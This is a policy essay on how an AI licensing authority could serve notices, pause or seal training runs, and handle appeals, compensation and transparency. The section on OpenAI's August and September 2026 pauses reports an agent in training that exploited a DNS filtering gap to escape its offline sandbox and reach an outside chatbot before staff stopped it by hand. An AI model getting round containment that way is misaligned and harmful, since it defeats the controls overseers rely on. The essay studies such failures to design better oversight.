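In the second step, the analyst works out what the records would show if the innocent explanation were true, then checks them. For example, if customers caused a jump in a data center's power use, demand should rise and fall with their working day. Training draws fairly steady power around the clock, with brief dips when the system saves a checkpoint. A surprisingly good test result can also have an innocent cause, since the training data may have included the answers.

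The developer often knows the explanation already, so the notice can ask for it. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on notices of violation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the commission can ask for a reply by a set date, and an inadequate reply may lead to an order or a formal demand for information. Asking doesn't commit the commission to a decision, because any order is issued separately. The same sequence would work for a review notice, although a review notice doesn't allege a violation.

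Asking the developer a question sometimes gives it too much warning. If the example model has 200 billion parameters, a complete checkpoint takes up about 2.8 terabytes, and the developer could copy it to another company over a 10-gigabit connection in under 40 minutes. When asking the question, the case officer can reduce the risk of losing evidence by also ordering the developer to preserve its logs and checkpoints. If officials have a specific reason to expect evasion, they should skip the question and record that reason.

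Other agencies can comment while the developer prepares its answer. An intelligence service, for instance, might know something about the customer. An agency that doesn't respond should be treated as having no comment, since the model clause doesn't require any other agency's agreement.

The Director then decides. If the evidence supports a notice but not a hold, the notice goes out alone.

A forged stop order would be an easy way to sabotage a competitor, so the notice should carry a digital signature, and the recipient should confirm it by calling a number already in the register. The case officer should also send a copy to the data center's operator. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) cites experts who point out that large models run across many data centers, and that the AI company may not control all of them.

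In the example, the developer answers by early evening. It confirms that the training data include the toxicity measurements and says that drug designers use them to screen out harmful proteins. Such screening is common and the explanation is probably true, but a model that can recognize a toxic protein may also help somebody design one. The Director signs the notice at 11 p.m., and the developer confirms receipt before midnight. By then the run has used about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 40 percent of its planned total.

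### What the notice must contain

Export law is a poor guide to what a notice should contain. BIS also has an is-informed power over imports of hardware for internet-connected vehicles. The rule, in CustomsMobile's *“Is-informed” notices*, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a specific authorization because an activity "could constitute a prohibited transaction". The rule specifies who may authorize the notice but does not require the notice to include any facts. BIS must give a fuller explanation when it formally charges a company with a violation; its letter must set out the essential facts, the provisions involved, the possible sanctions and the right to a hearing.

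A review notice can include most of the charging letter's contents without the accusation. The second column shows how the Director might fill in the example notice.

| Required item | Entry in the example notice |
|---|---|
| Developer and run | The developer's legal name, the run's registration number, and training derived from the run |
| Class authorization displaced | The medical-technology class, for this training only |
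| Legal ground | The run may produce a model capable of causing a listed harm, namely help with biological weapons |
| Facts that the Director can disclose | The model is learning to design proteins, and its training data include toxicity measurements |
| What must stop | Nothing immediately; training must stop at the end of day 22 or at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, whichever comes first, unless the Director has licensed it |
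| What may continue | Training within those limits, tests on checkpoints, security work and all other registered runs |
| Information required | Within two days: a list of the training data, test results, containment measures and access to the day-12 checkpoint |
| Deadline for a decision | End of day 21 |
| Expiry date of the notice | Day 42 |
| Route of appeal | The body that hears challenges, its emergency contact and the time limit |

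The Director leaves out the dataset's name because only a few employees may know it, so naming it could identify the source. The developer can answer the concern without the name. If the Director also left out that the concern is about toxicity, the developer would have to guess which of its thousands of data files mattered.

The run needs both a date limit and a compute limit because a developer could easily get around a date limit alone. At its registered pace, the run would reach about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of day 22. If the developer doubled the number of chips, it could finish the whole run on day 21. The compute limit prevents this without slowing a run that keeps to its registered pace. The decision is due a day before the limits apply, so the run should not have to stop just because officials are slow.

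OpenAI itself wants developers to prepare much of the required information anyway. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a requirement for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Such documents would speed up a review, but they are not enough alone. A week before that paper, one of OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet, and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The Director therefore asks for access to the checkpoint as well as the documents.

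### Vague wording stops more than it needs to

If the Director did order a hold and wrote that the developer must "cease all work on the medical model and related systems", the developer's lawyers would have to decide whether "related" covers a second run that uses the same data-loading software. They would also have to decide whether the order bars security patches and the tests that the Licensing Office needs for its own review. If a wrong guess could bring penalties, they would tell the engineers to stop everything. The review would then slow down because nobody could test the model, and if the second run was as large as the first, the cost of the hold would double to about 786,000 dollars a day.

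The June letter to Anthropic placed a restriction on foreigners, which led the company to cut off Americans too. A better hold would name the run and forbid one act: "no further updates to the parameters of this run, or of any copy of it, after the next checkpoint". For reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, the hold should also specify whether the model may keep generating, because an agent with access to tools can do damage even if its parameters don't change.

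### Why a run differs from a shipment

If an exporter gets a letter before its pumps ship, the delay may lose it a customer, but the pumps don't become more dangerous while they sit in the warehouse. Enforcement is also fairly simple. A BIS rule (Federal Register, 2020) covers what the agency's enforcement officers may do to make sure exports comply, and an officer on a dock can at least see whether a container is still there.

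A model in training becomes more capable every day while officials deliberate, and the danger may not grow evenly. Developers often finish a run by training on their best data with smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters, and the model can improve markedly in that phase. A test on day 12 may therefore be a poor guide to the model's abilities on day 30.

The run may also end before the review does. A 60-day review that starts at the end of day 12 finishes on day 72. Without a hold or some other limit, the model will have been complete for 42 days by then. The authority could in theory order the developer to return to the day-12 checkpoint and delete everything produced after it, but it would have no reliable way to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

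### Four options for a run in progress

In a common training setup, a checkpoint uses 2 bytes per parameter for the weight itself and another 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that guide the next adjustment. For a model with 200 billion parameters, the checkpoint takes up 2.8 terabytes, of which the weights are 0.4 terabytes. The weights alone are enough to use the model, so a hold that covers "the checkpoint" must also cover any separate copy of them.

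**Continue with reporting.** The run continues, and the developer sends the authority daily figures on operations used, changes to the data, test results and security alerts. The developer loses little except staff time, although close monitoring can require a lot of compute when a run involves agents with tools. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) that it monitors. The authority loses time because the model keeps improving.

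To check the reports, an inspector can ask for two checkpoints 100 steps apart and repeat the training between them with the declared data. If each step of the example run processes 16 million tokens, repeating 100 steps costs about $2,700 in computing. The result should closely match the second checkpoint, though rounding differences usually prevent an exact match. This check can expose false declarations about the data used in those steps, but not a second run the developer never declared.

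**Continue to a compute ceiling.** Engineers can convert a compute ceiling into a step number. Training an ordinary model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so one step of the example run takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^7) ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 operations. The run would therefore reach a ceiling of 5 × 10^24 FLOP at about step 260,000, between five and six days after the notice. The training program can stop automatically at that step, and the authority can compare the step count with power records and repeated segments.

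The ceiling gives reviewers a few days before the developer loses any computing time, but nobody knows which abilities will appear before step 260,000. The developer could also start the final phase of small adjustments early to get a usable model out of the shortened run.

**Pausing at the next checkpoint** means the program saves its full state and stops. Engineers routinely resume runs from a saved state because something often breaks in a cluster of thousands of chips. If the example run saves every three hours, waiting for the next save allows at most another 0.4 percent of the planned training. Stopping immediately would lose up to three hours of work, worth about $49,000.

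If the run is paused, the developer loses time and may lose its place in the queue for rented chips. Reviewers can still test the saved model. Low power use would confirm that the chips are idle, but if the developer switches them to other work, only job records or an on-site inspector can show that the paused run is not continuing on them.

**Stop and seal the saved model.** The developer encrypts the checkpoint so that opening it requires two keys, one held by the authority, and deletes its working copies. The authority records a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so it can later confirm that the sealed copy hasn't changed. The hash can't rule out other copies, so the authority would have to check for those using storage records, logs of outgoing data and sworn statements from employees. Sealing also makes the review harder, because both sides must open the file for each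 test.

The next table compares the options for the example run. The costs are an upper limit because they are calculated as if the chips sit idle whenever the run is stopped.

| Option after day 12 | Total training by day 22 | Idle computing, 10-day review | Idle computing, 60-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with reporting | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | None | None, but the run ends on day 30 |
| Continue to 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 million dollars | 21.4 million dollars |
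| Pause at the next checkpoint | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.9 million dollars | 23.6 million dollars |
| Stop and seal | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.9 million dollars | 23.6 million dollars |

A 60-day hold could idle twice as much computing as the entire run needs. The developer would reassign the chips or abandon the model long before the hold ended. So the authority has to finish its review within days or accept that a hold will probably amount to a ban.

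The best option depends on the concern. If the register lists the wrong number of chips, reporting is enough. A ceiling suits concerns about what the model may learn later, and a pause suits failed containment, because a model that can already reach the internet is dangerous at its current size. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in showed isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A promise to build a better isolated environment is therefore a weak reason to let such a run continue. Sealing makes sense mainly when officials fear that somebody will steal, move or secretly use the weights.

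Every option except the first limits the run. A limit that cuts the run below its registered pace counts as a hold, so it needs the stronger evidence. In the example, the Director chooses reporting and includes the two outer limits in the notice.

### What OpenAI managed in August and September 2026

No regulator is known to have put a training run on hold, so the best evidence of what is feasible comes from a company that stopped its own run.

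After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first paused all research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then examined the workloads one by one. Its two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training continued, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. On August 18, a significant number of workloads for its Astra models still had to be moved to more secure systems.

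OpenAI could therefore stop only some of its training, and it could start with a broad pause and narrow it later. But sorting the training took weeks, even for people who knew the systems. If a regulator ordered a broad stop and promised to refine it later, the stop could easily last as long as a 30-day run.

The September 20 episode was a harder test. An agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. According to Stan, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

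At the example run's speed, a delay of two and a half hours adds about 0.35 percent of the planned training. That hardly matters if the hold is meant to stop a model from learning more, but an agent already on the internet could break into something in that time.

OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had checked the fix and tested the system further. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company planned a new run instead of resuming the affected model. A stop can therefore mean losing all the earlier training, though here the company chose to start over. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Those eleven days give some support for a review of about ten days, at least when the question is narrow and the reviewers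 built the system.

OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central system that stops model output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. It covers every research inference workload, including the generation of answers during reinforcement learning, and is supposed to stop output if the system itself fails. At that speed, a legal order to halt a reinforcement learning run could take effect within a minute of reaching the right person.

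The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop, so they exclude the time spent on detection, argument and legal advice. The figure also applies to stopping a model's output. A model in pre-training reads a fixed dataset and doesn't need to generate answers, so stopping that kind of run may require a different command. OpenAI also supplied the figure itself. The company announced a 30-minute rule for pausing in August, but a month later pausing took five times that long. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the same rule, but that description doesn't confirm that the procedure works.

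Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to halt development on Friday, September 25, five days after the date OpenAI later gave for the start of the halt. Both dates can be right if staff stopped one run on the 20th and the others later in the week. An authority enforcing a hold would need a log of which jobs stopped and when.

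Outside observers could test such claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that in November the company began letting four organizations, including the evaluation group METR, assess its models and monitoring on site. A regulator could ask these assessors to watch an unannounced stop drill. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a regulator would need inspectors whom the developer could not remove. Drills would be useful in any case, since Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

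### Who should pay for a mistaken hold

If the review clears the example run after a 10-day hold, the developer has lost up to 3.9 million dollars of computing without having done anything wrong. Exporters generally have to absorb such losses, as Nvidia did when it took a 4.5 billion dollar charge for the H20. One can defend leaving the loss with the developer as a cost of working in a dangerous field, especially when the developer could have prevented the suspicion with a fuller registration.

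Still, the hold protects the public at one company's expense. If the authority doesn't have to pay for mistaken holds, it will tend to order too many and let them last too long. Compensation would also make an honest developer less afraid to report bad news.

However, officials who have to pay from their own budget may hesitate when they should act. To avoid paying, they might also look for some small fault in every run they have held. And a cleared run doesn't prove that the hold was a mistake, because officials may have had good reason for it at the time.

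A shared fund would deal with most of this. Suppose the authority orders two 10-day holds a year on runs like the example, and one turns out to be unnecessary. Compensation of 3.9 million dollars, spread over 200 registered runs, comes to about 20,000 dollars per run, less than 0.2 percent of the example run's cost. Developers should pay less for smaller runs, so a fee per operation would be fairer than a flat one. The fund would pay only for computing that the developer could not reasonably have used for something else, and an official outside the licensing team would decide the claims.

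The authority should pay from its own budget when the evidence did not meet the standard on the day of the decision, or when the review overran its deadline. Those are the authority's mistakes, and other developers shouldn't have to insure against them. The developer could still pay the ordinary expense of answering questions as part of the price of a class authorization.

### How failures show up in the file

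The most obvious sign of trouble is a reason dated later than the decision. Suppose that on day 14 a test shows that the day-12 checkpoint can design a working toxin, and an official adds the result to the reasons for the day-12 notice. The result might justify a hold under a new decision dated day 14, but it can't show that the Director had enough evidence on day 12. The Office can discourage such additions by taking a hash of the file at signing and depositing the hash with an outside body, so that any later change can be detected.

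Selective treatment is harder to spot because the evidence is in other files. Before signing, the case officer should search the register for similar runs and note why each one is or is not getting a notice. A file with no such search would itself be suspicious. If four other medical runs train on protein data, there may be a good reason to act on only one, such as a report of toxicity measurements in that run alone. If all five use the same dataset and the authority sends a notice only to the company that has been criticizing the government, the search record will make that choice hard to explain.

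Each extension needs to be compared with the previous one. A legitimate extension usually has a new cause, such as a late answer from the developer or an ambiguous test that reviewers have to repeat, rather than the same paragraph with a new date. For the example run, a 10-day hold with two 10-day extensions idles $11.8 million of computing, as much as the whole run was supposed to cost. If the authority asked the developer nothing and tested nothing between those extensions, it was probably using the hold as a ban.

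## Reviewing, contesting and ending a notice

By the end of day 14, the developer in the example run must hand over its list of training data, its test results and access to the day-12 checkpoint. The Director then has seven days to decide, and a late decision could stop a harmless run at the end of day 22.

### What the review has to decide

The Director should compare the run's risk with the risk the regulator accepted for every run when it authorized medical training as a class, not with zero risk. The review has to establish whether this run is materially riskier than the accepted level and, if it is, whether conditions could bring the risk back down.

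Reviewers can test what the model can do on day 12, but they also need a forecast for the remaining 18 days. The developer can help by training two small models, one with the toxicity measurements and one without. If each used 1 percent of the main run's computing, the pair would cost about $236,000. A clear difference between them would show that the dataset matters. Finding no difference would be less informative, because some abilities appear only in larger models.

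The developer should also explain who will have access to the finished model and propose its own conditions, since it knows which ones would cost it little. If it offers to drop the toxicity data from the rest of the run, the model will still retain what it has already learned from them. If the data entered the run at the end of day 8, the Director could require the developer to go back to the checkpoint from that day. This would discard 13 days of training, worth about $5.1 million, if the decision came on day 21, or seven days, worth $2.8 million, if it came on day 15.

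| Outcome | When it fits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the class | The run is no riskier than the class assumed | The limits end, and the Director may not send another notice on the same facts |
| License with conditions | The run is riskier, but the developer can reduce the risk | Training continues under the conditions |
| Refusal | No workable condition reduces the risk enough | Training stops, and a separate decision covers the weights |

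The separate decision matters because a refusal on day 21 leaves the developer with a model that has completed 70 percent of its planned training, and the model clause doesn't stop the developer from using that model or selling access to it.

### How a presumption of denial turns a notice into a ban

Many reviews will be inconclusive, and a presumption of denial decides all of them against the developer. In the earlier hypothetical, an authority acts on a single signal and sends about seven notices a year. About 1.2 of them concern runs outside the class, and 5.9 concern runs that belong in it. If 40 percent of reviews in each group are inconclusive, a Director who refuses every unclear case will stop about 2.4 runs a year that belong in the class to stop 0.5 that don't.

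One could defend refusing a run on a 17 percent suspicion if the possible harm were large enough, but the developer would lose the whole run. Counting only the 11.8 million dollars of computing, refusal makes sense only if the average avoidable loss exceeds about 70 million dollars. The threshold for a review is about 3 million dollars.

A narrow presumption against the developer is easier to justify. If the developer refuses to provide the checkpoint, or deletes the logs after being ordered to preserve them, the Director should be free to assume that the missing evidence was unfavorable. Otherwise the developer would gain by withholding or destroying evidence.

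The notice also needs a rule for when the Director doesn't decide on time, since under the example notice the run would stop if the Director did nothing. It would be better to move both limits back by one day's training for each day that the decision is late. The Director could still order a hold if the evidence supported one.

### The clinical hold as a worked procedure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a comparable system for decades. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an investigational new drug application. The application takes effect and the trial may start after 30 days unless FDA orders a clinical hold under 21 CFR 312.42. FDA can also use a hold to suspend a trial already under way. In fiscal 2013, its main drug center received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 (8.9 percent) on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of those 125 became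 active within a year.

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the regulation's grounds for holding a trial. The agency can hold an early trial if it would expose people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the investigators are not qualified, if the brochure for investigators is misleading, or if the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks. FDA can hold a later trial on any of these grounds, or if the design is clearly too poor to answer the research question.

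FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for the agency's own staff, sets out the steps:

1. Staff try to resolve the problem with the company first, unless patients face immediate and serious risk.
2. A division director decides and may not delegate the decision further down. The order can go out by telephone.
3. Within 30 days of the hold, the company receives a letter with the specific reasons and the steps it must take. Staff label any lesser concerns as "nonhold issues".
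4. The company sends a complete response, meaning one that addresses every deficiency in the letter. If staff think something is missing, they tell the company within 14 days.
5. Within 30 days of a complete response, FDA lifts the hold, replaces it with a partial one or keeps it, and gives its reasons.

Under the definition in step 4, a response is complete if it *addresses* every deficiency, even if it doesn't *resolve* them all, so officials can't keep the clock from starting just because the answers don't convince them. A moratorium regulator should copy this definition. It should also copy the separation of nonhold issues, so that a developer that receives a list of 15 complaints knows which two are stopping its run.

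If FDA misses the deadline, staff are supposed to call the company and discuss progress, but the trial stays on hold until the agency gives permission. A company that disagrees with the reasons for the hold can use FDA's ombudsman and dispute procedures. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, FDA may classify the application as inactive.

FDA can act on very little evidence when the harm is grave. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the agency put two of Regenxbio's gene therapies on hold after a preliminary analysis of one brain tumor in one participant. That participant had received only one of the two therapies. The agency presumably extended the hold to the second because of what the products have in common, which resembles extending a review notice to a related training run.

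### Where the likeness to training fails

The most obvious difference is speed. FDA may take 30 days to give its reasons in writing and another 30 to answer the company's response. Those 60 days are twice the length of the example run, and they don't include the time the company takes to respond. The example notice already contains the reasons for it, and its timetable allows seven days for the answer. A completeness check would have to finish within hours.

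A clinical hold also removes most of the danger it addresses, because the company stops enrolling people and patients already in the trial normally come off the drug. But when a developer pauses a training run, the model keeps everything it has learned, and anyone who copies the weights can use them.

FDA can usually name the study that would settle its concern. *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), the National Institutes of Health's advice for companies, explains that a sponsor worried about impurities may need to run more studies or change its manufacturing process, and that it can discuss the choice of test animal with FDA before it applies. No comparable set of accepted tests exists for a half-trained model. It would therefore be dangerous to copy FDA's insufficient-information ground for a hold, because there is always insufficient information about what a model will be able to do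 after another 18 days of training. The AI version should apply only when the Director names an item that the developer could supply and hasn't.

Drug companies also have a strong reason to cooperate, since they will need the same agency's approval to sell the drug. The example regime covers only training, so a developer doesn't need approval to sell its trained model. Once its training run is over, being on bad terms with the Licensing Office might not hurt it until its next run.

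### What courts can review under export law

A developer that thinks a notice is wrong will want to challenge it in court. Most challenges to a US agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important fact or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

The recipient of an is-informed letter can't use that test. 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts functions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's chapter on judicial review and its main procedural requirements, with two exceptions for certain penalty proceedings. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it.

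The second argument rarely works. One example is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In July 2020, the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List after concluding that it used forced labor, which the company denies. Changji and its parent sued under ECRA, the Administrative Procedure Act and the Constitution's guarantee of due process, but in asking for an immediate injunction they argued only that the department had exceeded its powers.

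They lost in both courts. To win, a company has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. Changji argued that ECRA allows listings over weapons and military threats but not over human rights abuses. The judges found that the statute did not clearly prohibit listings over human rights abuses.

Anthropic or its customer Legion would have had the same difficulty with the June letter. Whether using a model online counts as an export is debatable, and this test tends to favor the government on debatable questions. The vagueness of "unacceptable risk" also helps the government, because it makes it hard to show that an official exceeded the limit.

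A moratorium law should not include ECRA's exemption from judicial review. The usual argument for the exemption is that export decisions involve foreign policy, which judges are poorly placed to assess. But a notice about a domestic training run will depend mostly on specific technical facts, which a judge can check. Congress could keep ordinary court review and still let the Director act without a long hearing first.

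### Anthropic v. Department of War

Two courts reached opposite conclusions in 2026 about another government action against Anthropic. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

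On August 27, 2026, the federal trial court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). The court found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that it wrote after two of the three challenged actions. In the memo, it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had also told the company that a deal was "very close" just after designating it a danger.

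The department had also misunderstood the technology. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company has no access to the models once the department has deployed them. Anthropic could have explained this in one meeting, and the court held that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.

Four weeks later, a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

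| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk of sabotage | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Chiefly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
| When the company should be heard | Before the decision, because nothing was urgent | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterward were enough |

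The two courts disagreed partly because the cases involved different statutes. The California case also covered the President's order to all agencies and the ban on private dealings with military contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. But the courts also read the motive differently. Judge Karen Henderson later dissented from the appeals panel's decision. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had told the government's lawyer at the hearing, "I don't see any evidence of maliciousness".

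The government appealed an earlier injunction in the California case, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the ruling would expose American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

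Neither case concerns ECRA or training. If the California court had been reviewing an is-informed letter, it could not have made its findings under the Administrative Procedure Act, and Anthropic would have depended mainly on its constitutional claims. The California court's reasoning on retaliation is probably the closer guide for a moratorium regulator. The D.C. Circuit upheld the government's decision, as a customer, about what to buy, whereas a licensing office that stops a private run is regulating. Courts give the government less room to penalize speech when it regulates than when it manages its own contracts.

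Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, the government has to prove that it would have acted anyway, not just that it could have. A Director who has sent a notice to an outspoken critic will therefore need the file's dated reasons and its record of the search for similar runs.

### Evidence that the developer can't see

Some notices will rest on classified intelligence. American courts usually let the government show such material to the judge alone, so the company has to argue against evidence it hasn't read. But the Northern District of California, drawing on earlier D.C. Circuit decisions, wrote that the government must disclose the unclassified material behind a national security designation and allow at least a written rebuttal, unless there is a specific need for urgency. Doing so would have been easy in that case, since the government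 later filed its entire record on the public docket.

Courts have also looked for ways to share part of the secret material. In a 2012 case about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, a federal appeals court faulted the government for not trying to provide an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. British courts can appoint a "special advocate", a cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party but generally can't discuss the evidence with that party. The advocate can challenge a weak source but may miss an innocent explanation that only the company knows.

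Reviewers should depend less on secret evidence as a review goes on. A secret report may be the only reason to look at a run on day 12, but by day 21 the reviewers have the developer's data and have tested its model. If the report was right, they should be able to find support for it there. A sensible rule would let secret evidence alone justify a notice or a short hold, but not a refusal. Some reports can't be checked this way because they concern facts outside the developer's files, such as a customer's hidden link to a weapons program. In that case the authority could license the run on the condition that the customer never gets the model, which would reveal the suspicion but not its source.

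### Acting first and hearing the developer soon after

Ordinary litigation is too slow to protect a 30-day training run. Anthropic filed both its cases on March 9, 2026. The California court granted a preliminary injunction after 17 days, which is fast. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit took 28 days to reject an emergency request for a stay and 200 days from filing to reach its final decision. In rejecting the stay, it cited the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". If a developer sued on day 13 and the court ruled as quickly as the California court did, the first ruling would come on day 30.

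US law allows the government to act before a hearing when waiting would defeat the purpose. It can freeze the assets of a suspected terrorist group without warning because the group might otherwise move the money. The statute in the D.C. Circuit case lets an agency head delay notice for an urgent national security interest, but the company must get notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable afterward. A developer that could quickly copy its checkpoint to another company presents a similar risk, but only if officials have some reason to think it would do so.

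The example notice doesn't need such an exception, because the developer can be heard before it loses anything. The case officer questioned the developer before the Director signed, and training may continue for ten more days.

Whether to hear the developer first is a harder choice for an immediate hold. A three-day wait for a hearing would allow another 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP of training, a tenth of the run. Holding first and hearing the developer within three days would cost the developer up to 1.2 million dollars in idle chips if the hold was wrong. When the evidence meets the standard for a hold, the risk of a wrong hold seems more acceptable, because money can compensate for a delay but might not undo a theft or an escape.

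This argument depends on the hearing taking place. An official from outside the Licensing Office should lead it, with a technical adviser, and decide only whether the evidence supports stopping the training run while the review continues. If no hearing has taken place after three days, the hold should end automatically unless the developer asked for the delay. An appeal to a court could follow, but by then someone independent would have looked at the evidence.

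Three days may be too short for a developer to answer a complicated charge, and a hearing officer who hears only alarming evidence may nearly always side with the authority. The developer could ask for a second hearing once it has test results. The public record should show how often the officer lifts a hold, because if none are lifted over several years, the hearings are probably a formality.

### Expiry, release criteria and conversion into a rule

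Section 6 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act allows the government to restrict individual transactions and actions "in order to avert a danger" (English text carried by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body). Such an order lapses after six months unless a regulation imposes the same restriction. The government can therefore act at once against one company, but it must issue a public rule to make the restriction last.

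Six months is about six times the length of the example run, so a training notice needs a much shorter limit. The example notice expires on day 42. Even with that limit, if the run stopped on day 22 and the notice stayed in force until it expired, the developer would lose 20 days of computing, worth up to $7.9 million. Expiry is a backstop against officials who forget a case or avoid deciding it, but the expiry date doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed.

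With written release criteria, a developer knows what it must do to end a notice. The Director might promise to return the run to its class if the developer removes the toxicity data, goes back to the day-8 checkpoint and passes a named test of protein design. Anthropic had no such guidance in June, when the government announced no criteria before it lifted its controls. However, a developer may train its model to pass the named test without making it safer. The Director can reduce this risk by naming in the notice the ability that reviewers will measure and keeping the exact questions secret. If reviewers discover a new danger, they should open a new decision rather than quietly add a criterion to the old one.

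When several developers pose the same risk, the authority should convert the notices into a general rule, as BIS did with the 2022 chip letters. After, say, three notices on the same ground within a year, the law could require the Director to propose a change to the class or publish a reason for not doing so. Without this requirement, an authority might prefer to keep sending letters, which are quicker to write and easier to bargain over than a rule.

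A rule that replaces individual notices can be too broad. Suppose 40 of the 200 registered runs use protein data and three of them have received notices. At 500,000 dollars per review, requiring a license for all 40 would cost about 20 million dollars, compared with 1.5 million for the three. The better rule might add a condition to the medical class that excludes toxicity measurements unless the developer restricts access to the model. Existing notices on that ground should end when the rule takes effect, so that no developer has to satisfy both.

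These methods work best together. The criteria let a developer end the notice early by fixing the problem, the expiry date limits how long officials can wait, and the conversion rule prevents a private requirement from becoming permanent policy.

### What to publish

Outsiders can't judge an authority that publishes only its successes, or nothing. Even FDA's system has this weakness. Information about clinical holds comes from company disclosures, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*, which cites a year-long partial hold on a sickle cell therapy. Information about is-informed letters also comes from company disclosures.

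The Licensing Office should publish one line for each notice, with the case number, the class, the legal ground, whether there was a hold, the dates of service and decision, any extensions, and the outcome. It should count developers that abandoned their runs separately from those that received a refusal, because otherwise the record would not show that a notice had ended a project. It should also publish the number of registered runs, since seven notices among 20 runs is a much higher rate than seven among 200.

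Review outcomes would show whether the authority is using its power as intended. If it sends notices when it sees about a 17 percent chance that a run doesn't belong in its class, roughly five in six of the reviewed runs should turn out to belong. A refusal rate of 90 percent would suggest that the authority had started treating notices as bans, or that it was waiting for near-proof before sending one. If every reviewed run returned to its class for several years, the signals used to send notices would be poor or the reviews too lenient.

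Favoritism is harder to detect from counts alone. Suppose five developers each register a fifth of the runs, and one of them receives four of the year's seven notices. If a fair authority's notices fell at random, there would still be about a 17 percent chance that some developer would receive four or more, although the chance for any particular developer would be only about 3 percent. An outsider can use the counts to decide where to look, but somebody then has to read the files.

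An inspector from outside the Licensing Office should have access to every file, including the classified parts and the files on runs that officials considered for a notice but did not issue one. The inspector could report each year on whether similar runs received similar treatment. The Office should name developers only after the review ends, because a name published on day 13 could hurt a company whose run returns to class authorization on day 21. It could delay publication further to protect a source, but it should include the case in the counts from the start. Developers should be free to speak about their own notices, subject to secrecy about the source, because a company that believes officials have singled it out is most likely to notice a pattern of unequal treatment.
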